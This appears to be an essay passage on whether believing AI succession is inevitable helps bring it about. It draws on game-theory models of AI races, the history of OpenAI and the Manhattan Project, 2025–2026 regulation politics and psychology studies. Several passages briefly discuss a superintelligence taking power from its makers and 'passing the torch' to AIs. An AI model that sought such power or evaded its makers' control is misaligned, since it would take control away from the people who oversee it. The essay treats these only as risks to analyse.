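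Someone who accepts the inevitability premise may be making the mistake Biggs describes. Like the British driver, an AI executive who says "we all keep building because each of us expects the others to" understands the process and could say what would change it. An executive who says that succession will come whatever anyone does has left expectations out of the explanation. If expectations are the cause, he is in the teacher's position.

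### Four kinds of belief

A self-fulfilling belief becomes true only because people hold it and act on it, as at Millingville's bank. A self-reinforcing belief makes the predicted outcome more likely but is not enough to bring it about. Merton's essay contains a good example, though he called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. When two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each responds to the other's moves by stockpiling arms and men. The expectation of war then "helps create the actuality", which still leaves some chance of peace.

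A self-defeating belief helps prevent what it predicts. In Buck's example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe him and use their land for other things, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. A merely accurate belief, such as the astronomers' forecast of the comet's return, has no effect on the outcome.

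Kopec argues that strictly self-fulfilling predictions hardly ever occur in social life, because chance nearly always affects the result. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin to decide. Jones can win only if all ten tosses go his way, a chance of less than one in a thousand. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Now Smith needs all ten tosses. The announcement has turned Jones's almost certain defeat into an almost certain victory, but it was not strictly sufficient, since Smith could still have won all ten tosses. Kopec therefore proposes judging a prediction by how much it changes the probability of the event, which makes self-fulfilment a matter of degree.

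### When restraint depends on trust

The stag hunt, also known as the assurance game or trust dilemma, is a standard example in game theory of a situation in which expectations decide the outcome. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. The stag is worth far more than a hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. So each hunter wants to hunt the stag if he trusts the other to do the same, and a hare if he doesn't.

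In the AI case, two governments take the place of the hunters, and each can either restrain development or race. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists government A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better to restrain if B restrains (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0), and the same is true for B. If both restrain or both race, neither side would gain by switching alone, so these are the game's two equilibria. Both governments prefer joint restraint, but they can get stuck in the race.

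Suppose A thinks B will show restraint with probability x. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of 4x, and racing gives 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x, so restraint is the better choice only if x is above two thirds. If two governments each think the other is 70 per cent likely to show restraint, both will do so. Lower that figure to 60 per cent and both will race, even though the technology and their interests are unchanged. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so assumes even odds, will also race. A government convinced that succession is inevitable already believes that somebody will go on building, so its x is likely to be low.

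The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if one payoff changes, so that a government that races while the other restrains gets 5 instead of 3. Racing then gives A an average of 2 + 3x, which is higher than the 4x from restraining for every possible x. Each government races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 4. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would restrain, A would get its highest payoff by racing. The two sides need something that changes the payoffs, such as a treaty with penalties.

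Moravec's argument that a country which stops alone will lose to its rivals holds in both games, since that country gets 0 in each. The games differ in how a country would act if it were *sure* that its rival had stopped, and his argument does not establish which way it would act.

### Which game is AI development?

People who favour racing tend to describe a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from that model but revises the payoffs to include the dangers that a race would make worse and the ways cooperation could reduce them. Joint restraint then becomes better than racing alone, which makes the game a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches the same result in answer to the claim that a race to superintelligence is unfortunate but inevitable. It argues that such a race would be extremely dangerous to the states running it, so restraint would serve their own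 interests and would not require them to act for humanity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI safety, classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

Most of this disagreement is about what the winner of the race would gain. Continuing to race after a rival had stopped might be worth a great deal if the first country to build a superintelligence could control it, but would be worth very little if the machine would take power from its makers along with everyone else. Anyone who accepts Sutton's last step, from intelligence to power, should expect the makers to lose control. People who believe succession is inevitable therefore have a reason to think that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, at least between governments that want to stay in charge.

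He can reasonably answer that governments act on what they believe, and that a government confident of controlling its own superintelligence will race even if its confidence is misplaced. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the same problem among companies. Those that underrate the risks see less reason to cooperate, and more cautious companies then have less reason to trust them. But evidence can change a mistaken belief about the payoffs. Although persuading a government that its rival will hold back doesn't change its best choice in a prisoner's dilemma, persuading it that it would not control what it built could turn the game into a stag hunt.

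Repetition can have a similar effect. If the same parties meet repeatedly, each can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. Companies that share safety practices year after year might be in this position. The effect would be weaker in a race that one side expects to win outright, because the loser could not retaliate afterwards.

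*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a harsher set of payoffs. In each round, two players who develop AI unsafely earn 2 each, while two careful players earn 1 each. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the careful one earns 0.6. A player therefore earns more in any round by being unsafe, whatever the other does. Since both earn more when both are unsafe than when both are careful, players who thought only about the current round would go on racing even if they trusted each other completely. Care can be the better choice only over the whole race, because unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always careful can expect a total of 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so care is better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per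 cent.

The payoffs are so sensitive to assumptions that the term "AI race" doesn't tell us which game countries are playing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the choice between racing and pausing depend on how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner would gain, how much harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do and how uncertain everyone is. They argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. If governments consider losing control harmful enough, they are in the kind of game where expectations matter most.

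### A small model of belief and outcome

A game with two players and two choices can't represent everyone whose decisions affect succession, but a simple model can capture the general effect of belief. Let q be the average credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that succession will happen, among the people whose choices affect it, and let p be the actual probability that it will. If belief weakens preventive effort, p will rise as q rises. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

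Suppose first that the feedback is strong. When q is below 0.5, enough people work on prevention to hold p at 0.2, but when q is above 0.5, they give up and p jumps to 0.95. A trusted forecaster who announces a 20 per cent chance of succession will be right, because people who believe her will keep working. She would also be right if she announced 95 per cent, because they would give up. Only people's starting belief determines which forecast is accurate. Out of a hundred worlds where people accepted the 95 per cent forecast, about 95 would end in succession, and in about 75 of those, people could have avoided it by believing the 20 per cent forecast.

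With moderate feedback, let p = 0.3 + 0.5q. Belief now makes succession more likely but cannot make it nearly certain. If q starts at 0.9, p is 0.75. When people notice this and lower their credence to 0.75, p falls to 0.675. Both keep falling towards 0.6, the only forecast that remains correct after everyone has accepted it.

Economists once worried that there might be no forecast that stays true once the public reacts to it, since allowing for the reaction changes the forecast, which changes the reaction, and so on without end. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a public prediction can be correct under fairly general conditions. Roughly, if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, at least one forecast stays true after the public reacts. Grunberg and Modigliani defended their theorem against Buck in *Reflexive Prediction*.

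But people may never settle on 0.6. A campaign that kept q at 0.9 would hold p at 0.75. The campaigners would be exaggerating the risk while also raising it by 15 percentage points. With a yearly event such as a harvest, people would find out that the forecasts ran too high. Succession would happen at most once, so people would have no track record for correcting the forecasts.

Suppose the feedback is weak, with p = 0.85 + 0.1q. Belief and probability then both settle near 0.94. Even if everyone became certain that succession would never happen, p would fall only to 0.85. Belief has little effect in this case, so the complaint that people who predict succession are helping to cause it would be true but minor.

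Belief in succession could also make it less likely. A forecast of succession may frighten people into taking precautions, as the wheat forecast led the growers to act, while people who think succession very unlikely see no need for them. Suppose p = 0.9 − 0.5q. This rule settles at 0.6, as the moderate-feedback rule did, but a campaign that holds q at 0.9 now lowers p to 0.45.

| Feedback (illustrative) | Where q and p agree | p if q stays at 0.1 | p if q stays at 0.9 |
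|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2 or 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Weak | about 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Reversed | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Two experts could therefore agree that the chance of succession is 60 per cent and still disagree about whether it is wise to say that succession is coming, because that figure does not show whether saying so would make succession more or less likely. Real feedback may also change direction as q rises, since a moderate warning may rouse people but certainty may discourage them.

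### What a fulfilled forecast proves

Suppose that most people come to believe in succession and that it then happens. Believers will be right to say that events confirmed their forecast. Whether events also showed that succession would have happened *whatever people did* is a separate question. It can be checked using Kopec's treatment of evidence, in which an observation supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more probable under the first than under the second.

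One hypothesis is that p is 0.95 whatever anyone believes, and the rival is the strong feedback described above. If q is high, both hypotheses give succession a probability of 0.95, so its arrival would be no reason to prefer either. If q is low, they give 0.95 and 0.2, and succession would favour the first by almost five to one. Succession would therefore count much in favour of "whatever we do" only if it happened despite widespread disbelief and serious efforts to prevent it.

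Weaker feedback makes a fulfilled prediction harder to interpret as evidence, but doesn't always make it worthless. In another of Kopec's examples, three voters toss coins to choose between two candidates, and an analyst who thinks that voter A will choose X predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, X is three times as likely to win if she is right about A as if she is wrong. If she announces the prediction and voter B backs X because of it, X is only twice as likely to win if she is right, so the victory is weaker evidence for her theory. If the voters react in other ways, the same victory can be stronger evidence for her theory or even evidence against it, so interpreting a fulfilled forecast requires knowing how people responded to it.

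Weak feedback between belief and outcome does not show that succession is inevitable. If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, changing what each side expects of the other may barely change p, but a treaty that changed the payoffs might change it a lot. The charge of self-fulfilment would then fail, but p(R), the probability of succession under a serious preventive effort, could still be low.

How much the objection matters therefore depends on how much p changes with q, which nobody can work out from definitions. Intuition is a poor guide even in the textbook case of a bank run. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American bank runs and finds clear evidence that a run could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals, but little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed were already in a different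 financial condition from those that survived. Large depositors had better information about the sound banks and continued to trust them, so a sound bank like Merton's Last National would probably have reopened.

A music experiment, also in Biggs's review, found something closer to moderate feedback. Salganik and Watts let people download songs from a website that displayed how popular each song was, then secretly reversed the ranking partway through. The worst songs gained downloads and the best ones lost them, so false beliefs about popularity partly came true. But over time, the very best songs climbed back. Defenders of the prudential case could say that AI, like those songs, will succeed because it is useful, whatever people are told about its prospects.

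Defenders can also question whether belief drives the behaviour. Merton held that white Americans underfunded black schools because they thought black children less able, and then cited the poor results as proof. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little. Developers who call succession inevitable may likewise be doing work they would do anyway, for money or curiosity. If so, q could fall a long way without slowing anyone down.

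Merton did have a historical test for another of his examples. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers, and the excluded workers, who had few other ways to find a job, often did break strikes. When some industries opened their unions, black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in those industries, which is strong evidence that exclusion had been the cause. Nobody can run the coming decades twice with different values of q, so the evidence about succession has to come from studying each step separately: whether people who think it inevitable do less to prevent it, and whether what they would have done could have worked.

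## How talk of inevitability affects pauses, regulation and alignment work

People who become convinced that nobody can stop advanced AI may act on that belief rather than wait passively. They may found or join a company to build it first, tell legislators that a law would be pointless, or spend their careers trying to make the result safe, which is a kind of preventive effort. There are documented cases of all these responses. In most of them, though, people also had financial or competitive reasons to act as they did, so the effect of the belief itself is hard to measure.

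### Racing to be first

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) explain how believing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks, is inevitable could lead people to race to build it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asserted in 1983 that technology would inevitably carry humanity past a point of no return. Ten years later he added a reason: a superintelligence would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build one.

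Fisher and Severini turn Vinge's reason into a warning. A company or government that thinks AGI is certain expects somebody to gain the advantage of having it first, so it tries to get there first, and its rivals do the same. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. They think more doubt would give governments and companies room to influence what happens.

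Their evidence consists of books and essays, which do not show what any competitor would have done with a different belief. The mechanism also does not require a belief that AGI is inevitable. A company may race if it thinks AGI is feasible, very valuable and within a rival's reach, even if it gives the project only a 30 per cent chance of success. Certainty that AI development can't be stopped matters because it rules out trying to stop it, leaving only the choice of who should build AI.

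Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, reasoned this way in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from court records. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", perhaps under a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world, and promised that the project would comply with and aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

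A month later, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI. He also proposed delaying a planned letter on AI regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed, as Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows. Altman's reason may have been tactical, since he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was published. By November, he planned to have the nonprofit's bylaws require its board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. OpenAI announced itself publicly in December.

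OpenAI did much to speed up the technology. Drago traces the AI investment boom to its decision to release ChatGPT, which he says most people there did not expect to succeed. Hagy (2023) reported that by July 2023 Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence. In a 2025 interview quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Works Closely With xAI*, Musk justified competing with Altman by the same reasoning Altman had used in 2015. He said he had been slow to work on AI and robots because he did not want to make *Terminator* real, but he came to realise that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and preferred to be a participant.

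The 2015 email is good evidence that Altman believed AI was inevitable when he proposed the laboratory, but weaker evidence that this belief made him propose it. The belief gave him a reason to build AI himself only when combined with his view that Google was the wrong company to get there first.

### A race against a programme that had stopped

Altman's comparison was unfortunate, because the original Manhattan Project is a well-documented case of people hurrying to build a dangerous technology before a rival who had already dropped out. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy nucleus, and Szilard came to believe that the Allies were racing Hitler. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme, which Roosevelt approved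 in October 1941.

The following June, Hitler decided against a comparable effort, as Ruhl and Belfield recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His armaments chief and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons programmes needed the materials and workers. Unaware of this, the Manhattan Project's leaders still feared a German bomb, and General Leslie Groves ordered an intelligence mission to find out how far the Germans had got, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

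Belfield's longer account, *Are you really in a race?*, suggests that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. In its peak year the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and caught up so fast only because its spies had taken so much information from the project. The scientists had feared that a totalitarian enemy would get the bomb. Germany never did, but by acting on that fear they helped the Soviet Union get it.

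Ruhl and Belfield concede that the scientists were right to start, given what they knew in 1942. The dates support this, since Roosevelt had approved the programme eight months before Hitler decided against one. The later work is harder to defend. By 1945 the project could continue without the fear of Germany that had started it. Germany surrendered in May, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned on learning that there was no German bomb to beat.

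A similar mistake started a second American sprint in the late 1950s. Intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. The Army and Navy had doubted the earlier figures, but officials sidelined their objections, and secrecy kept the true number from most of the people working on the problem. Belfield thinks the scare brought the missile build-up forward by about five years.

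Neither case quite involves a belief in inevitability. Szilard thought that Germany was building the bomb, not that the bomb was inevitable, and a good spy in Berlin could have corrected him. AI executives often hold the vaguer belief that *somebody* will build superintelligence. No intelligence report can refute that, because if one company or country stops, others could still build it. A mistaken belief of this kind could therefore last much longer than the fear of a German bomb.

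Beliefs about rivals can make a competitor race harder, but they can also lead it to drop out. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, cites work on both effects. A competitor that overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, which raises the risk. One that learns it is far behind may stop competing, which lowers the risk. A government told that AI is coming and the race is close will probably speed up, but one told that AI is coming and it has already lost might stop.

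Ord (2022) studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about AI, but warns that AI may not follow the same course. The world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote, and he thought the competitors might be companies rather than national programmes. Mistaken fear of an enemy explains less about why companies build, because customers and shareholders give them a reason to.

### Recruiting engineers and investors

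The founders of Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, openly use the claim of inevitability to recruit. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put up. They then argue that people should hasten full automation because it would bring medical cures and enormous wealth. They finish with an advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers."

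The promised cures give an engineer a reason to do the work, and believing the outcome is inevitable eases her worry that the work might do harm. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that human wages had a one in three chance of crashing below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. An engineer who accepted those odds might not want to hasten the crash. But if she also believes that others would build the same machines in much the same way without her, she can take the job and feel no responsibility for what follows. Drago calls this way of thinking the automators' most effective recruiting tactic and thinks it becomes more seductive as the stakes rise.

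His argument from scarce talent implies that the people a company gains most by persuading are also the ones for whom "it would happen without me" is least likely to be true. A researcher who has just turned down a billion dollars can't say it with much confidence, though a programmer whom Mechanize could replace next week can say it honestly.

Drago has no figures on how many engineers the argument has persuaded. People join AI start-ups for the pay and the interesting problems, and the joking tone of the advertisement suggests that the founders were writing for readers who already liked the idea. The founders may also believe what they wrote. A sincere belief can still attract recruits, but an engineer who would have joined for the salary anyway is not evidence that the argument persuades people.

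AI companies also need investors. OpenAI (2024) writes that it came to realise AGI would take far more resources than it had first imagined, and that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The blogger jodi7768 argues in *The inevitability fetish* that companies need talk of inevitability to raise the rest of the money. Without such talk, they couldn't fund the data, computing power and energy they need, and AI would become less inevitable. Each investor would then be putting money in because he expects the others to, as in Merton's bank run in reverse.

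Still, an investor has to believe that a particular company will profit from AI, not just that AI is coming. If AI would arrive on the same date whoever built it, he has less reason to pay a high price for any one company. A reader of the essay objected in a comment that volunteers already develop AI models and give them away, so inevitability is not merely a story for investors. That may well be true of current models, but it is less convincing for stronger ones, which somebody would have to pay to train.

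### Arguments against pauses and regulation

In politics it is often unclear whether "we can't stop it" is a prediction or an instruction. On 23 July 2025, President Trump told an audience of industry leaders that AI was "a beautiful baby that's born" and that the country had to let it thrive. He said "We can't stop it with politics", or with "foolish rules" (Michigan Public, 2025). If he meant that rules could not affect AI, there was little reason to protect it from them. Calling it a baby suggests he meant that nobody *should* stop it. He was signing orders to speed up permits for data centres and to finance exports of technology, and those orders had the same effect whichever he meant. jodi7768 complains of this shift from "you can't stop it" to "you should not stop it" and then to "you should build it as fast as you can".

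Eleven months later, in June 2026, the same administration banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that it had to use export-control law because the United States had no laws specifically on AI safety. That month, Trump also signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. The ban shows that the government can influence the technology when it wants to, though such a brief ban falls far short of preventing AI succession.

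Opponents of regulation more often say that somebody else will build AI. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, identifies fear of China as their main argument. When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Trump rejected it, answering, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Yet Amodei was not proposing that America stop alone, since he had asked for both negotiations with China and safety standards among democracies.

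Neither Trump nor David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, opposed a slowdown on the grounds that machines would take over regardless. Trump, the most powerful opponent of a slowdown, called the fears a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world, so he denies that succession will happen at all. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals, and said that any company frightened by its own unreleased models was free to slow down. His reply assumes that slowing down is possible.

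Congress has acted as though it can control AI. Some members have tried to reduce regulation. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Republicans were again trying to block the enforcement of state AI laws. But later drafts combined that aim with new federal powers. One of them, a House proposal from June 2026, would have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

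In September, Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws too, but they also wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Nine days later, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The sponsors of these proposals must believe that a government can affect what AI companies build.

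None of this had produced a comprehensive law by autumn. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass between the end of September and the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Garekar attributes the inaction to political division, which also stalls many bills on subjects that nobody considers inevitable.

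A politician can also accept the argument that "others will build it" and still support a good deal of regulation. In November 2026, the newly re-elected Democratic senator John Hickenlooper argued that America should race China but regulate the most advanced models as it regulates nuclear weapons and aeroplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). His position would not satisfy anyone who wants a long pause.

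Talk of inevitability may discourage lawmakers in ways that the public record misses. A legislator who privately thinks that a pause is hopeless does not draft a bill for one, so this kind of defeatism would be hard to detect even if it were common. But lawmakers became more willing to act in 2026, when people were often calling AI unstoppable, so the talk cannot have had an overwhelming effect on them.

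### Two effects on alignment work

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti criticises people who have not given up on AI safety. He writes that many safety researchers think superintelligence is inevitable and, if it goes right, extremely desirable. He describes a typical safety organisation as expecting superhuman AI within a few years and working to make sure it goes well, without asking whether anyone should stop it. He thinks these researchers spend their time looking for solutions to problems that may have none.

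Borretti gives the example of a future in which machines do every job better than people, and the government taxes the machine economy to pay everyone an income. The state no longer needs its citizens' labour, and with a superintelligence watching each of them it has no reason to fear a revolt, so it has no clear reason to keep paying them. Researchers who take superintelligence for granted reply that society will need laws and institutions to keep the state in check. Borretti thinks that no law can protect people who have become economically useless, and that the only solution is not to build the superintelligence.

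The researchers have a good answer, which Borretti himself states. If superintelligence is coming anyway and failing to align it means certain death, it is rational to look for a way to align it even when the problem looks impossible. The disagreement is then about whether those two premises are true, and some arithmetic shows how much depends on them.

The probability of disaster from superintelligence is *b*(1 − *a*), where *b* is the probability that somebody builds one and *a* is the probability that it is aligned if somebody does. If *b* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.3, both invented figures, the probability of disaster is 0.63. Suppose a group of researchers could either raise *a* to 0.4 by working on alignment or lower *b* to 0.7 by working on prevention. Alignment work would reduce the risk to 0.54 and prevention would reduce it to 0.49, so prevention would be the better choice. If they could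 lower *b* only to 0.85, prevention would leave the risk at about 0.6, and alignment work would be better. In general, prevention is the better choice when it would cut *b* by a larger proportion than alignment work would cut 1 − *a*.

By this rule, even a researcher who thinks superintelligence is 99 per cent likely may do better to work on prevention. She can dismiss prevention without doing the calculation only if she thinks no effort would lower *b* at all.

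Borretti overstates how many researchers ignore prevention. He quotes Nate Soares on the wonders that an aligned superintelligence could bring, but Soares also thinks nobody should try to build one now. In a 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the technology.

The expectation of superintelligence is also why much of the alignment field exists, and to that extent it works like the forecast of a wheat glut that made growers plant less wheat. A forecast that superintelligence is likely unless people act is enough to have this effect. The further claim that nobody can prevent it has the narrower effect of moving people from work on pauses and regulation into alignment work. Both kinds of work aim to prevent succession, so the move makes succession more likely only if those people would have achieved more by working for a pause.

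The belief that AI succession is inevitable may also change what people hope alignment will achieve, from keeping AI under human direction to arranging a decent handover. Borretti mentions a scenario called *AI 2040*, which ends with humans solving alignment but still "passing the torch" to AIs that run the world for their benefit.

Musk may be a more extreme case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concludes that Musk does not seem very concerned about whether humans survive and has decided he will be content as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. He adds that the former members of the safety team at xAI, Musk's AI company, have left, and that Musk regards safety teams as powerless and useful only for reassuring outsiders. One possible reading is that Musk feared AI, decided it was happening with or without him, joined in, and ended up at peace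 with being replaced. But Mowshowitz is a critic interpreting an interview, and no one can tell from it whether resignation changed Musk's values or only gave him a way to describe them. Musk also indicated agreement with the call for a slowdown in September 2026, which suggests he had not wholly given up on prevention.

### What money and rivalry would have done anyway

The AI race cannot be divided into a share due to belief in inevitability and a share due to profit, because the two causes work together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a founder has a 10 per cent chance of starting an AI laboratory if he has neither a commercial motive nor a belief that AI is unstoppable. The belief alone raises this to 15 per cent, the motive alone to 40 per cent, and the two together to 80 per cent. Counting the belief first credits it with 5 of the 70 added percentage points, while counting the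 motive first credits the belief with 40, and both calculations are correct.

It is more useful to ask what would change if the belief went away and the incentives stayed. In the example, the founder's chance would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. For OpenAI, the answer probably depends on the year. In 2015 Altman proposed a nonprofit, and profit does not explain that plan very well, though he wanted to offer its staff start-up-like pay. By September 2017, other motives were prominent in the emails that Internal Tech Emails reproduces. The co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman admitted that hopes of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They told Musk that absolute control was evidently very important to him, and they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive.

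Rivalry was present throughout, and Musk wrote in a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". If he and Altman had thought in 2015, when they co-founded OpenAI, that people could stop AI, they might have spent their money and influence on stopping it. If they had changed their minds two years later, salaries, equity and a quarrel about who was in charge would have stood in the way. The Manhattan Project similarly began because of a belief that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, and it continued after Germany surrendered.

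By 2026 the incentives had grown much stronger. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield worried that fear of a Chinese project would push the United States into a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he put at about $84 billion a year. AI companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by Borretti's account, without waiting for a national project. Investors who supply such sums expect a return whether or not anyone writes about inevitability.

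Belief in inevitability explains even less of the opposition to regulation. Trump wants to beat China and does not think AI is dangerous, and both would give him reason to reject a slowdown even if he thought one was feasible. Talk of unstoppable AI may make his position sound more respectable, but he would probably hold it anyway.

The belief that people can't stop AI is most likely to have an effect of its own among alignment researchers, because alignment and prevention appeal to people with similar fears. But even among these researchers, money could also explain the choice of alignment over prevention. AI companies employ alignment researchers and have no comparable reason to pay people to campaign for shutting the companies down. A researcher who has never considered prevention may have absorbed the premise that Borretti attacks, or she may have gone where the jobs were. To tell which,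 one would have to compare researchers who had the same job offers but different beliefs about whether people could stop AI. Psychologists can come closer to this comparison in experiments by telling only some subjects that an outcome is certain and keeping everyone's rewards the same.

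## What studies show about people who think an outcome is certain

In the week before the November 2000 American presidential election, three psychologists surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and the Stanford campus. The survey opened with a forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections almost exactly. Some people read that Al Gore would win by 51 per cent to 43, others that George W. Bush would win by the same margin, and the rest that the result would be closer or a tie. Everyone then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

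*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reported that supporters of both parties in the 2000 US presidential election tended to like a candidate more when he seemed more likely to win. Republicans did this for both Bush and Gore. Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell, but they liked Bush only slightly more as his chances rose, and that trend might have been due to chance. The forecasts had no detectable effect on people who supported neither party. Psychologists call this rationalisation, meaning that people see an outcome more favourably because they expect to have to live with it.

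Readers can also learn from an election forecast what other voters want, so some of these people may have been copying the majority. To rule that out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Students who thought a large increase was more likely minded it less, and students who thought a large cut was less likely wanted it less. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to how students felt about it.

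The students always preferred fee cuts to increases, and likelihood only narrowed the gap. The stated odds also had a modest effect on what people believed. In a separate group of 183 students, those who read "20 per cent" rated the change's likelihood at 4.3 out of 9 on average, and those who read "80 per cent" rated it at 6.0. Firmer beliefs might have changed attitudes more.

If people respond to AI succession as these students responded to tuition, the prudential case and the value case are less separate than they look. Someone who accepts that machines will take over anyway should begin to find the prospect less bad, and may then find the arguments that it would be good more convincing. But nobody in either study had to act on their views, and a student who minded a fee increase a little less might still have marched against it.

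### Certain and almost certain

Older research had found the opposite reaction. In a 1966 experiment, people rated a record as much more desirable once they learned that they could not choose it as a gift. Psychologists call this reactance, the tendency to value a freedom more when someone threatens it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and react against it when it might not take effect.

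In the first experiment, 76 students read a text in which experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing else. Another group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The remaining students read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who read that the law was certain liked lower limits more than those who read only the recommendation. Students who read that it was probable liked them less than the recommendation-only group did, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often.

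The second experiment, with 258 American adults, was about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India, so that both groups would get the same hints about whether a ban was a good idea. Participants who thought a US ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who read that there was only a "quite small" chance that officials would reject it said that it mattered more, and they were about as defiant as people who thought rejection was a reasonable possibility.

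This is hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which an 80 per cent chance was enough to soften students' opposition. One possible explanation is that the drivers knew a vote was still to come and could picture somebody voting no, whereas the students had only a percentage. If so, people's reactions depend less on the odds than on whether they can see a point at which the outcome might be stopped. A forecaster who puts succession at 95 per cent but mentions that governments are discussing a treaty could then provoke resistance, while a campaigner who says that nobody can stop succession could remove that resistance, even though their probabilities are nearly the same.

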